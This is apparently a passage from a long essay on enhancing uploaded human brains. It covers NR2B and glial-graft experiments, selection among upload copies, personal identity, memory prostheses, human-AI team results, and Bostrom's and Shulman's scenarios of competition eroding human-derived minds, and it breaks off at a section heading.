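The best-known attempt to improve a healthy brain changed the amount of one protein, NR2B, which is part of some NMDA receptors. These receptors sit on synapses and open only when the sending neuron has released the chemical glutamate and the receiving neuron is already active. Calcium then flows in and starts the changes that strengthen the synapse. Receptors with NR2B stay open longer, and young animals have more of them than adults do.

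In 1999 Ya-Ping Tang and colleagues bred mice that made extra NR2B in the forebrain. These mice learned faster and remembered longer than ordinary mice. According to the review *NMDA Receptor Dependent Long-term Potentiation in Chronic Pain*, the extra NR2B reversed the usual age-related change in the receptors. In a later study, *Forebrain NR2B Overexpression Facilitating the Prefrontal Cortex Long-Term Potentiation*, researchers stimulated slices of prefrontal cortex with rapid pulses. Signals across the synapses rose to 174% of their starting strength in the altered mice, compared with 137% in normal mice. The altered mice also had better working memory. In *Genetic Enhancement of Memory and Long-Term Potentiation but Not CA1 Long-Term Depression*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2009) also improved memory in rats this way.

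The extra NR2B also made lasting pain worse. The altered mice reacted normally to brief pain, but one and three days after an injection that caused inflammation, they were more sensitive to touch than normal mice, according to *Investigation of Molecular Mechanism of Chronic Pain in the Anterior Cingulate Cortex*. Another review, *Plasticity of NMDA receptor NR2B subunit in memory and chronic pain*, suggests that this may help explain why a normal brain doesn't raise its own NR2B when it learns.

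An emulation might avoid this drawback. It has no tissue to inflame unless its simulation includes a body that can become inflamed, and engineers could leave the areas that process pain unchanged.

The evidence for other chemical changes is weaker. In *KL1 Domain of Longevity Factor Klotho Mimics the Metabolome of Cognitive Stimulation*, a fragment of the protein klotho improved cognition in young mice, but one measurement of its effect on synapses used brain slices from only three treated mice and five untreated ones.

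### Adding cells and changing how they learn

The closest thing to an experiment on extra brain tissue is a 2013 study by Xiaoning Han and colleagues at the University of Rochester. They grafted human glial progenitors, which become the brain's support cells, into the forebrains of newborn mice whose immune systems couldn't reject them. The review *Human astrocytes* reports that the cells spread through the cortex and hippocampus and grew into astrocytes as large and complex as those in people. Signals travel about three times as fast in human astrocytes as in mouse astrocytes, according to *Future think*, a comment on brain augmentation.

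*Modeling and Targeting Neuroglial Interactions with Human Pluripotent Stem Cell Models* reports that mice given human cells had stronger synaptic transmission and learned better. Mice given mouse cells didn't improve, so the surgery itself wasn't the cause.

Newer work shows how hard such effects are to predict. In *Human PSEN1 Mutant Glia Improve Spatial Learning and Memory in Aged Mice*, the grafted cells survived for at least 18 months. Some carried a mutation that causes early Alzheimer's disease in people, and the mice given these cells had better spatial memory, especially the males. The researchers advise caution in interpreting the result, which seems wise.

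Tang's and Han's experiments both borrowed features that already worked in nature. Tang's used receptors like those of young animals, and Han's used astrocytes from a species with a much more capable brain. Humans have no more capable species to borrow from. Engineers could combine settings from many scanned people, such as one person's memory and another's concentration, but these might not work well together, and each ability would be no better than the best found in humans today.

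Learning rules are harder to improve than the NR2B results suggest, because synapses also have to weaken when their signals don't match. *Molecular and Genetic Determinants of the NMDA Receptor for Superior Learning* compared mice that had different versions of the receptor. Changes that made synapses strengthen more improved memory if they left weakening alone, but made memory worse if they also interfered with weakening. The researchers' explanation is that weakening removes unrelated connections, which would otherwise act as background noise.

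A full redesign could raise intelligence the most, because the mind would no longer be limited to what evolution happened to find, but it could also destroy the wish to go on living. In *Embracing competitive developments*, the neuroscientist Koene argues that a mind without a fixed, built-in purpose may become passive or end itself, and that human intelligence may be so finely balanced that most changes would threaten its survival. He still promotes emulation because it gives access to every operation in the brain, so people could try changes gradually.

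### Where evolution left room for improvement

If a small change would make people much more intelligent, we would expect evolution to have made it already. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Algernon's Law*, concluded that any simple, major improvement to human intelligence must have been a disadvantage overall. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, proposed asking, before trying an enhancement, why we haven't already evolved to be that way. If nobody can think of a good answer, the enhancement probably has a hidden drawback.

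They describe three kinds of good answer. A compromise that suited hunter-gatherers may no longer suit us because conditions have changed. We may want happiness or mathematical talent, while evolution selected for surviving descendants. Or evolution may have been unable to produce the trait. It can't build silicon chips, for example, and it gets stuck when every small step towards a better design makes things worse. It is also slow. A recessive mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% takes 9,200 generations, or about 230,000 years, to spread from one in ten thousand copies of a gene to half of them.

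Evolution's failure to make human brains larger is little evidence that a larger emulated brain would work badly. The human brain makes up 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy, or about 60% in newborns. A baby's head also has to fit through the birth canal. Neither constraint applies to an emulation, which needs no food and has no skull.

An emulation could also reassign parts of its existing brain. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) suggest in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* that people today might benefit from handling abstract symbols better, even if that left less cortex for smell, planning movements or navigating by landmarks. An emulation doing office work would have little need for smell, and the change wouldn't require more chips.

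The benefit of enlarging an emulated brain is hard to estimate. Bostrom and colleagues put the correlation between brain size and cognitive ability in humans at about 0.4. If that correlation is entirely causal, and brain size has a standard deviation of about a tenth of the average, then doubling the brain would increase its size by ten standard deviations and raise ability by four, or 60 IQ points. This is a wild extrapolation, because nobody has a brain near that large. Doubling the brain would also at least double the memory that the emulation needs, and therefore its price.

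A good result on the test removes one reason for doubt, but it doesn't show how to build the improvement. Evolution produced the wiring for 86 billion neurons, and engineers who wanted twice as many would have to work out how to wire the rest. The new neurons would probably also need years of experience before they were useful.

### Why an upgraded brain might break

Even a change that passes the test may fail, because the parts of the brain evolved together and each works properly only if the others behave roughly as usual. Williams syndrome, in which people lack a small region of chromosome 7, is a possible example. The back of their cortex is unusually small, while the front is close to normal. They are extremely sociable and talk well for their overall ability, but they struggle with simple shape puzzles, and as children they show little fear of strangers.

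The anthropologist Terrence Deacon suggests that frontal signals dominate in these brains because the other regions are too weak to compete. If so, enlarging the frontal cortex of a healthy brain might have similar effects. Another possible explanation is that these children practice the skills they find easiest, though that wouldn't explain their lack of fear.

The brain also works only within a narrow range of chemical conditions. Drugs or lack of sleep can make a previously healthy person psychotic. But many people recover surprisingly well from strokes, so the brain can adapt to some kinds of damage. This ability may not extend to upgrades, because brains evolved under frequent injury but were never upgraded.

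If each upgrade has a 95% chance of leaving the rest of the brain in working order, the chance that twenty in a row all work is only 36%. Backups help a lot, because engineers can undo any failure they notice. If they notice 99% of failures, the chance that the emulation has a hidden fault after a hundred upgrades is only about 5%. But some faults would appear only years after testing ended. Engineers might never recognize a slow change in what the emulation wants as a fault, and the emulation itself would be even less likely to.

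### Improving uploads by selection

Farmers bred better wheat long before anyone knew about genes, and engineers who don't understand the brain could try something similar. One proposal is to run an evolutionary algorithm on uploads. Engineers would make many copies of an emulation, change each one slightly at random, test them all, keep the best and repeat. (Selection can also happen unplanned, when customers hire some copies more often than others.)

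Most changes to a working brain do harm, so suppose that random changes lower IQ by one point on average, with a standard deviation of one point. The best of a thousand randomly changed copies will typically score 3.24 points above their average, and so 2.24 points above the original. Forty-five rounds, each starting from the best copy of the previous one, would add about 100 points.

This works only if the test is very accurate. If the test has a typical error of e points, the expected gain per round is

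gain = 3.24 ÷ √(1 + e²) − 1

If the test has an error of three points, about that of a good IQ test, the gain is almost zero, because the top-scoring copy is mostly lucky. Engineers could reduce the error by giving each copy many different tests, restarting it from the same saved state so that it never got tired. But at Binder's prices, one round with a thousand copies working forty hours each would cost at least $320 million.

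Many of the copies would also be mentally damaged. The people most likely to run the procedure on themselves would be those who didn't mind this, and early uploads may be unusually willing to take risks anyway. So the people who run it could easily be those least likely to do it carefully.

Value drift is another problem. The test measures intelligence, and nothing in the procedure preserves the emulation's values. If each round shifts them by one unit in a random direction, 45 rounds will typically move them about seven units. If the test happens to reward a trait such as ruthlessness, the shifts all go in the same direction and add up to 45 units.

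One remedy in the proposal is to leave long gaps between rounds so that the improved minds can work out how to reduce the drift. Another is to stop early and have these minds design an AI with well-chosen aims, but this is now mostly pointless because designed AI is arriving first. Both remedies require everyone with the technology to hold back, so the proposal favors strict regulation or a monopoly. Long gaps would be very expensive for a company competing with AI that improves every few months.

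### How changeable emulations would be

Hanson's forecast depends on emulations staying recognizably human for a long time. According to a review of his book on the blog Bayesian Investor, Hanson allows for some quick adjustments that at most double IQ before returns diminish. In a question-and-answer session excerpted in *A Few Places Will Let Ems Go Wild*, he agreed that emulations would eventually find ways to become smarter but wasn't sure it would "make much difference".

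If 40 extra IQ points raise a country's productivity by half, as estimated, and each further 40 points did the same, going from 100 to 200 would multiply output by 1.5 to the power of 2.5, or about 2.8. This is only a rough check, because IQ scores rank people against each other, so 200 has no clear meaning, and a country's average is a poor guide to research, where one brilliant person can do what a thousand ordinary people can't. But 2.8 would have to be too low by a factor of several hundred for a doubled IQ to close a thousandfold price gap. If Hanson is right that emulations are hard to change, that hurts their chances against designed AI.

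*Uploaded Bonobos* (2015), a post on the same blog, gives a reason to doubt that the limit is so low. It imagines an uploaded bonobo that reaches human-level ability in one to ten years through better training, faster hardware and selection among slightly altered copies. The blogger gives at least a 20% chance that such a mind would then improve at least as fast as a human who uploaded later. Bonobos have fairly general minds, and one named Kanzi learned a fair amount of language. If modest changes could bring a bonobo to human level, it would be odd for similar changes to do almost nothing for a human.

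The blogger's main doubt is that the bonobo's smaller brain may be a real limit. The two cases also differ because evolution has already produced human-level intelligence in a brain built on much the same plan as an ape's, but nobody has shown that such a brain can go beyond that level. If the bonobos did succeed, they would be another competitor for uploaded humans, since their minds wouldn't be derived from human ones.

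The discussion thread *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* takes the opposite view to Hanson's, opening with the hypothesis that emulations would be so easy to alter that they would soon stop being emulations. Engineers could make any neuron fire or change the number of receptors on any cell, and so change what the emulation finds pleasant. An employer would want more focused workers to whom it owed nothing, so it would keep altering its emulations until they were no longer persons. The thread assumes that experiments on emulations would be very cheap and could possibly number in the billions, which is impossible at $40,000 an hour. With much cheaper hardware, though, the incentives it describes would be strong.

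### When the result is somebody else

Chalmers sees four options for humans who share a world with superintelligent machines: extinction, isolation, inferiority or integration. Isolation would mean living apart from the machines, perhaps in a separate virtual world. Inferiority would mean living among them as lesser beings, which he thinks may be unworkable because the machines would be so much faster. He prefers integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves, probably by leaving their biology behind. Isolated or inferior humans would need laws or generous machines to keep even a small share of the world's resources. Integration is the only option in which humans could keep a large share by doing their work well.

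Whether anyone would survive integration depends on what makes a person the same person over time. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) imagines replacing one percent of a man's brain each month with circuits that do exactly the same job. After a hundred months, no biological brain is left. It is hard to believe that any single replacement kills him, and if he survives each one, he survives them all. Chalmers finds it very plausible that he survives.

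Those circuits leave the man's thinking unchanged, but enhancement is meant to change it. Chalmers nevertheless thinks a person could survive gradual enhancement, even into a wholly different cognitive architecture, as long as each stage had reasonable psychological continuity with the one before.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit gives a more useful way to measure what is lost. He argues that what matters is psychological links, such as memories, intentions and traits of character, rather than strict identity. Two stages of a life are strongly connected if they share at least half as many direct links as normally hold from one day to the next. They are continuous if a chain of strongly connected stages joins them. So an old man can be continuous with the boy he once was while having few direct links to him. On this view, survival can be a matter of degree because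 direct links are.

Chalmers finds it counterintuitive that survival could come in degrees, because the ordinary replacement of matter in our brains might then be slowly killing us. But Parfit measures survival by psychological links rather than matter, and people lose many of those links over fifty years.

Philosophers disagree about what makes someone the same person over time. In a 2009 survey that Chalmers cites, 34% leaned towards a psychological view of identity and 17% towards a biological one. Asked about a teleporter that rebuilds the traveler from new matter, 38% leaned towards survival and 31% towards death.

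In *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider questions whether a person would survive enhancement. People who hope to merge with AI often think of themselves as a pattern of information that could move from a brain to a computer. Enhancement changes that pattern, so they have to say how much of it can change before the person is gone, and it is hard to set a limit that isn't arbitrary.

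### One accountant in a hundred steps

Suppose an accountant uploads and decides to become competitive in a hundred steps. Each step changes a randomly chosen one percent of the settings behind her memories, skills, tastes and motives, and makes her 7% more productive. Before each step, the current version spends a week with a test copy of the next and can refuse the change, but she never does.

After n steps, a fraction 0.99ⁿ of her original settings remains unchanged, and her hourly output is 1.07ⁿ times what it was at the start.

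| Steps | Original settings left | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 22 | 80% | 4.4 times |
| 69 | 50% | 107 times |
| 100 | 37% | 868 times |

By the end, the uploaded accountant has nearly closed a thousandfold price gap. Each version shares 99% of its settings with the next, so by Parfit's definition she is continuous with her original self. But if we treat shared settings as a rough count of Parfit's direct links, she stops being strongly connected to that self at about step 69, when she is still roughly nine times too expensive.

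Her consent at every step is a weak safeguard, because each version judges the next by values that previous steps have already altered. If one step makes her slightly keener on change, every later version will agree more readily. The accountant might have cared most about her children and her cello when she uploaded, but the final version might care mainly about tax law and be happy with the change.

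She could protect herself by saving her original file and running it every few steps to ask for its approval. If the original refuses to go further once a fifth of her settings have changed, the process stops after 22 steps. She then gets 4.4 times as much done as before, which would be exceptional for an accountant, but she still costs over 200 times as much as an AI that does the same work.

A gain of 7% per step is also optimistic. If Hanson is right about the limits, all hundred steps together would multiply her output by only about 2.8, or about 1% per step. She could then lose most of her original settings and still be hundreds of times too expensive.

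Changes small enough to keep the person may therefore be too small to compete. Whether they are depends on the size of the price gap and on how much of the person is lost with each gain. Some improvements, such as extra speed or using the brain area for smell to do arithmetic, might take away almost nothing. With enough of these, the accountant could go much further and remain herself. But her competitors would be improving too. Sparrow (2015), in *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, warns of an "enhanced rat race" in which steady progress leaves each group of enhanced people at risk of being outcompeted by the next. Designed AI would make the race worse, because its developers can improve it without having to preserve a person.

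Losing the person doesn't automatically reduce the human-derived share. The accountant's final version still has over a third of her original settings, and if the basic layout of the brain is intact, she would probably count as a human-derived mind even if she is no longer the same person. But somebody has to pay for the changes. The accountant would pay a lot to survive, but much less to be replaced by a talented stranger. An employer doesn't mind hiring a stranger, but it has no reason to start from an accountant's brain if it can rent an AI that does the same work for less.

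## Joining emulated brains to designed AI modules

An employer could also leave the accountant's brain unchanged and connect it to designed AI. She would supply the judgment, and software would do the sums, look up the law and fill in the forms. The result would be a hybrid mind, in which emulated brain parts and AI modules work as one system. If hybrids did better work than AI alone, human-derived minds could keep a share of the income without beating AI at anything by themselves.

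### Four designs

The simplest design is an emulation that uses AI the way people do today, by typing requests and reading the answers. This leaves the brain model unchanged, but the emulation and the AI can exchange information only through the emulation's eyes and fingers.

Engineers could instead wire a module into the brain model. The module would read the activity of some neurons and make others fire, so the answer to a sum might simply come to mind.

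Uploaded humans could also connect their brains to each other. *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) describes artificial links between two or more brains. These links might only improve communication, or they might merge the minds into one. This would be the reverse of split-brain surgery, in which surgeons cut the roughly 200 million fibers that join the two halves of the brain. Merging could give an accountant a tax lawyer's memories, but the pair would still need twice as many chips as one emulation, so it would have to do more than twice as much work to become more competitive with AI.

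Finally, engineers could build an AI that includes partial emulations, which are working models of some of the brain's parts that aren't copies of any person. In the comments under Hanson's post about his Twitter polls, one reader expects partial emulations to do most jobs. A help-line worker could do without the circuits that make people mind insults, and a program that sorts satellite photos wouldn't need speech. Another reader objects that speech and general understanding are very valuable inside firms, so it would be odd to remove them.

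Of these designs, only using parts of an emulated brain as components makes the brain much cheaper to run. The price of an emulation depends on how much memory it needs, so a part with 1% of the brain's synapses would need about 200 chips on Binder's central estimate, and would cost $400 an hour instead of $40,000 for the whole brain. But a large AI that contained only 1% of a brain would hardly count as a human-derived mind.

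### Every brain has its own code

Two computers can exchange a file because both follow a published format, but brains have no shared format. The pattern of neurons that fires when the accountant thinks of a mortgage developed from her own experience, and the same pattern in another person's brain might mean nothing. *SRG 4*, a reading-group summary of part of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, gives this as Bostrom's reason for thinking that people will never download knowledge directly from one brain to another.

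Bostrom's other objections to brain implants were that surgery is dangerous, that our existing ways of getting information in and out of the brain are hard to improve on, and that the brain is probably limited by something other than its inputs. Emulations don't need surgery, but the last two objections apply to them as well.

People's neural responses to the same stimulus differ substantially, even though they perceive and behave in very similar ways (*Task-guided cross-subject latent alignment*, 2026). A module therefore has to learn the code of the particular brain it joins. This usually means recording the brain's activity while the person looks at known pictures or does known tasks, and training a program to link the activity to those pictures or tasks.

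The codes turn out to have more in common than one might expect. Jassim, Bosch and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Prediction Yields Cross-Subject Alignable Representations in Sensory-Evoked fMRI*, used brain scans of four people who had each looked at up to 10,000 photographs over 40 sessions. For each person, they trained a network to predict the activity in hidden regions of the brain from the visible regions during another viewing of the same picture. The trained network turns each scan into a list of numbers, z, which can be treated as a position in an abstract space. The researchers then looked for a map W from person A's space to person B's:

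z_B ≈ W · z_A, where WᵀW = I

The condition on W lets it rotate or reflect the space but not stretch it. If such a map works, two pictures that are close together in one person's space are about equally close in the other's. The researchers found these maps without using any pictures that both people had seen. A decoder trained on one person's scans could then describe and reconstruct what another person had seen, with most of the quality it achieved for the first person.

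*Beyond Reconstruction* (2026) reports a similar result for single concepts. The researchers extracted a direction representing "airplane" from one person's scans and added it to the decoded scans of another, and airplane-like shapes appeared in the reconstructed picture. They still needed a separately trained encoder for each person.

So the interface may be easier to build than Bostrom expected. But each point in such a scan averages the activity of a great many neurons, the subjects were only looking at pictures, and reading brain activity is easier than inducing it. To convey a legal argument to someone's brain, a module would have to activate the right neurons among billions, and the ideas in such an argument are much harder to map than airplanes.

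Emulated brains would be far easier to connect to designed modules than biological ones. Engineers could record every simulated neuron and replay the same moment as often as they liked. Copies of one person would also start with the same neural code, so an interface built for one copy would at first fit all the others. As the copies learned different things, their neural codes would diverge, and each interface would have to keep adjusting.

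### A module that helps people remember

The closest thing to a wired-in module today is an experimental memory prosthesis. It works on the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form new memories. Within the hippocampus, an area called CA3 sends signals to another called CA1. The prosthesis uses a multi-input, multi-output (MIMO) model, which predicts when CA1 neurons will fire from the recent firing in CA3. For each CA1 neuron, the model adds up three terms:

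w(t) = u(t) + a(t) + ε(t)

Here u is the effect of recent signals from CA3, a is the after-effect of the neuron's own last spikes, and ε is noise. The neuron fires when w crosses a threshold.

Researchers first tried this in rats after using chemicals to damage the connection from CA3 to CA1. According to the review *Memory Prosthesis*, a chip running the model bypassed the damage, and the rats scored over 90% on a memory task with the chip, compared with under 50% without it.

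Hampson, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, tested the method in people. Wake Forest Baptist's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018) explains that the eight patients had epilepsy and already had electrodes in their brains to locate their seizures. Each patient saw an image and, after a short delay, picked it out from several others. The team fitted the model to the trials the patient got right. When the patient did the task again, the team stimulated CA1 with the patterns the model predicted for successful memory. Scores rose by 37%. In a longer test, patients had to recognize photographs they had seen up to 75 minutes earlier, and their scores rose by 35%.

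A larger trial, reported in *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients* (Roeder, Riley and colleagues, 2022), drew on the same pool of patients and studied 25 people, some of whom received stimulation from a different model. Among those who received MIMO stimulation, five patients with impaired memory went from 55% correct to 73%, and six with normal memory went from 77% to 88%. Random patterns lowered the impaired group's score to 40%, so electrical stimulation alone can't explain the gain.

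The prosthesis produced a relative gain of 33% in the impaired group and 14.5% in the normal one, but people who already score 77% have less room to improve. Measured by mistakes avoided, the normal group gained more, making 48% fewer mistakes compared with 40% fewer in the impaired group. With groups this small, neither comparison is strong evidence about whether the prosthesis repairs memory better than it enhances it.

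The next study came closer to testing whether a chosen idea can be written into the brain. In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) gave each of 14 patients a fixed stimulation pattern for each of five categories, such as animals or tools, based on that patient's own recordings. Of 67 combinations of patient and category, memory improved significantly in 9 and got worse in 5. When the researchers deliberately used the wrong category's pattern, memory improved in 7 and got worse in 9. The stimulation clearly affected memory, but the researchers hadn't isolated a code for "animal". The study would also have missed most real effects, because each patient had only six or seven trials per category with the right pattern.

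The review *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks* (Mo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats the original result as a proof of concept that researchers still have to confirm in larger groups and on other tasks. Different brains may also share some of the code. In *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus*, patterns recorded in trained rats improved the memory of other rats that had never learned the hardest part of the task.

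An emulation would remove many of the practical limits. The 2024 trial could stimulate at most 16 channels per patient, while engineers could reach every neuron in a simulated hippocampus. A harder problem is that the MIMO model is trained on recordings of the patient's own brain doing the job well, which give it a correct answer to copy. Nobody can record the accountant's brain correctly reading a thousand contracts at once, because it has never done so.

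For a new ability like that, the brain would have to learn how to use the module. In Physics World's *neural prosthetic aims to boost memory*, Brent Roeder says that most brain interfaces already rely on the brain to work out what to do with the input, whereas his team tries to match what the brain is doing. An emulation could learn to use the module only if its makers had solved the problem of plasticity, and it might take as long as learning any other difficult skill.

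### Do people still add anything to a strong machine?

A good interface is useful only if the brain has something to contribute. Chess has the longest record of what people can add to a machine's play. In 1998, the year after a computer beat him in a match, Garry Kasparov played the first major "advanced chess" match, in which both players could consult a computer. A "freestyle" tournament in 2005 allowed any combination of people and machines. Strong players with laptops outperformed Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess. Two American amateurs running three ordinary computers won the event, and they were unusually good at deciding which positions the engines should examine more deeply. In a freestyle tournament as late as 2014, mixed teams won 53 games and engines playing alone won 42.

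Engines have since become so strong that human advice rarely helps them. In correspondence chess, where players may use engines and take days over a move, almost every game between top players is now a draw. Near-perfect play on both sides would also produce draws, so this doesn't quite prove that the people contribute nothing, but whatever they add rarely wins a game. In chess, people stayed useful for perhaps twenty years after machines overtook the best human players.

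*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best summary for other work. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. The table gives the effect of working together as Hedges' g, a difference measured in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Effect of combining (g) |
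|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, when people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, when the AI was better than people | −0.54 |
| The same, for decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating something | +0.19 (not significant) |

AI helped people, but on average a team of the two did worse than the better of them alone. In one experiment that used the same design for several tasks, people got 55% right when spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI got 73% and the team got 69%. When classifying photographs of birds, people got 81%, the AI again got 73% and the team got 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to ignore the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule good advice.

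In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision. It might work better to give the person and the AI only the steps each does best, but just three of the experiments tried this. Their average result was positive (+0.22) but far from statistically significant.

The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a more favorable result. Researchers combined over 40,000 diagnoses that doctors and AI models had made for more than 2,100 written cases, without anyone having to decide which doctor or model to trust. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only AI models, because people and machines made different mistakes.

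How long that advantage lasts depends on how fast the AI improves. Suppose a person and an AI both estimate the same quantity, with typical errors h and a, and a correlation of r between their errors. The best weighted average gives the person some positive weight only if

r < a ÷ h

If the AI's typical error is a tenth of the person's, adding the person's estimate helps only if the correlation between their errors is below 0.1. If their errors are uncorrelated, a weighted average of their estimates reduces the AI's typical error by 29% when the two are equally accurate, but by only 0.5% when the AI is ten times as accurate. A second AI built differently could also make different mistakes, at perhaps a thousandth of an emulation's price.

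People still help most with messy work. *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, reports that over about two years leading AI models became dramatically more accurate on two benchmarks, while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability here includes giving consistent results and avoiding disasters such as deleting a company's data.

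All these teams work through a screen, so they are much more like the emulation that uses AI as a tool than a brain with a module wired in. A wired-in module could train with its brain for years, whereas many people in the experiments had only just started using their AI. It could also pass on much more information, but that may not help, because Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing people the AI's confidence or explanations made no significant difference. Wiring also doesn't settle which part should prevail when the two disagree. If the module is usually right, letting the brain overrule it may make the hybrid worse.

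### The speed limit

Even a brain that improves the work can slow it down. Suppose a job takes an emulation ten hours, in steps that have to follow one another, and modules can take over nine of those hours. If the modules finish instantly, the remaining hour still takes an hour. The hybrid is ten times as fast as the emulation, and no improvement to the modules can make it faster. This is a case of Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing. If a fraction f of the original time goes to steps that must pass through the brain, and modules do the rest k times faster, then

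speedup = 1 ÷ (f + (1 − f) ÷ k)

If an emulation costs R times as much as an AI that does the same work, a hybrid costs (1 − f + fR) times as much as AI alone. The table assumes that R is 1,000 and that other users can rent the chips while the brain part is paused.

| Time that must pass through the brain | Speedup, modules 10 times faster | Speedup, modules 1,000 times faster | Highest possible speedup | Cost compared with AI alone |
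|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 | 500 times |
| A tenth | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 | 101 times |
| A hundredth | 9.2 | 91 | 100 | 11 times |
| A thousandth | 9.9 | 500 | 1,000 | 2 times |
| A ten-thousandth | 10 | 909 | 10,000 | 1.1 times |

Software companies have already run into this limit on speed. According to Narayanan, writing and debugging code was only about a third of the work to begin with, and the rest is deciding what to build, then testing, delivering and maintaining it. If AI made coding instantaneous and changed nothing else, a project would go only 1.5 times as fast.

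Running the emulated brain faster raises the hybrid's speed limit in proportion. Binder thinks today's chips allow roughly five times human speed at most. At that speed, a hybrid that sends a tenth of its work through the brain could run up to 50 times as fast as a human-speed emulation. Leaving biology behind, as Chalmers expected people to do, doesn't remove the limit if the emulated brain runs at five times human speed and the modules run at a thousand times.

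Cost is a tighter constraint than speed in most jobs. A firm that isn't in a hurry can run many slow hybrids side by side, but it pays for every hour of brain time. If the brain were to add only a tenth to the bill, it could do no more than a ten-thousandth of the work, or about fourteen seconds in a forty-hour week.

### When competitors would remove the human part

A hybrid keeps its human part as long as that part adds more value than it costs. In routine bookkeeping, fourteen seconds a week is probably too little to be useful. But if a human-derived mind could spot one dangerous flaw in the plans for a nuclear plant, the owners might pay twice the price of AI alone, or even a hundred times. Such a mind would do best in jobs where mistakes are very expensive and its mistakes differ from the AI's. Some of Hanson's broad, tangled tasks might be jobs of this kind.

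The case for keeping the emulated brain weakens as the modules improve. Faster modules don't reduce the time spent in the brain, so the brain takes up a growing share of the total time. If the modules also become more accurate, the brain has fewer mistakes to catch. Eventually, removing the brain makes the system faster and cheaper without making the work noticeably worse, and competitors who remove it can charge less. If every function of the brain is replaced this way, nothing human is left in the system.

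How quickly that happens depends partly on how hard it is to reorganize the work. Narayanan points out that factory owners gained little when they replaced steam engines with electric power and changed nothing else. The large gains came after they rearranged the whole factory, which took about 40 years. He expects AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, and he may be right. Firms could keep human steps for decades because everything around those steps is designed for a person. But at today's pace the economy would double fewer than three times in 40 years, so the delay would be short in the long run. New firms could also leave out the human steps from the beginning.

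### Setting aims instead of doing the work

Narayanan's answer is that people will move from rowing to steering. Machines will do more of the building, while people decide what is worth building and judge the results. This would suit a human-derived mind well, because choosing an aim can take very little time. A mind that spends an hour a year deciding what its modules should do will hardly slow them down or add to their cost.

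The emulated mind would have difficulty checking whether the modules have done what it wanted. If they run a thousand times faster than the mind, it would have nearly three years of their work to review each day. Reading all of it carefully would again limit the system to the mind's own speed. Leaving the review to another AI would save time, but the arrangement would then depend on that AI's alignment, meaning that it pursues the aims its makers intended. The experiment with hotel reviews also suggests that a mind that understands the work less well than its modules will often be wrong about when to overrule them.

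Competition also gives nobody a reason to keep a human-derived mind in charge. The work might be just as good if an AI set the aims or the modules kept following old instructions. A system that reinvests everything it earns may even grow faster than one that spends part of its income on things its human-derived mind enjoys. Narayanan argues that companies owned and run by AI would be a disaster for human dignity and democracy even if the AI were aligned, and that people should use policy to prevent them. This political reason for keeping humans in charge wouldn't help a hybrid win customers.

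The human part could still survive as an owner. Shareholders don't have to be better than a company's staff at anything, and they keep receiving profits as long as their claim on the company holds. A human-derived mind that owned its modules could similarly have a large income while doing almost none of the work, but owning them wouldn't require being joined to them.

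## Selection among copied minds: two scenarios by Bostrom and Shulman

Human-derived minds could dwindle or change beyond recognition without anyone deciding to replace them. This could happen through natural selection, which requires only that some kinds of mind copy themselves more often than others and that their copies inherit that tendency. Selection could work far faster on emulations than on people, because copying a file takes much less time than raising a child.

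In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom describes how competition could eliminate everything we value in uploads. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman argues that the winners would be groups of copies whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group.

### Buying better modules until nobody remains

In Bostrom's first scenario, uploads can buy parts for their own minds. In a passage that Kaj Sotala quotes in *Technology will destroy human nature*, Bostrom asks why an upload should know arithmetic if it can rent an arithmetic module whenever it does its accounts. The upload then adds a language module that puts its thoughts into words, and later an executive module that looks through its goals and manages its affairs. Each purchase improves the upload's work or lowers its costs, and the upload can then delete the part of its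 brain that used to do the job. Uploads that refuse have to keep paying to run their slower faculties, so they lose work to uploads that buy the modules. Eventually the modules do everything and no conscious experience remains.

At Binder's prices, an emulation would be very tempted to hand the work of a tenth of its synapses to cheap software, because doing so would save about $4,000 an hour.

The scenario depends on several assumptions. The brain's functions must be separable enough for bought modules to replace them, which may not be true if brain code is as tangled as Hanson thinks. The modules must also work without whatever makes experience possible. If consciousness helps a mind plan or learn, selection would favor keeping it, but nobody knows whether it does. Uploads must also keep buying modules even when they can foresee the outcome.

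That is easier to believe if the loss happens in small steps. The Bayesian Investor post *ems evolve* (2017) argues that if a single identifiable step removed consciousness, people could learn to recognize it and agree not to take it. But if an upload gives up a millionth of what it cares about at each step, no step looks worth refusing. The blogger takes some comfort in thinking that the last step would again be identifiable, and that an upload would have little selfish reason to take it. But an upload that had already taken the other 999,999 steps might not care about the last one.

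### Working all the time

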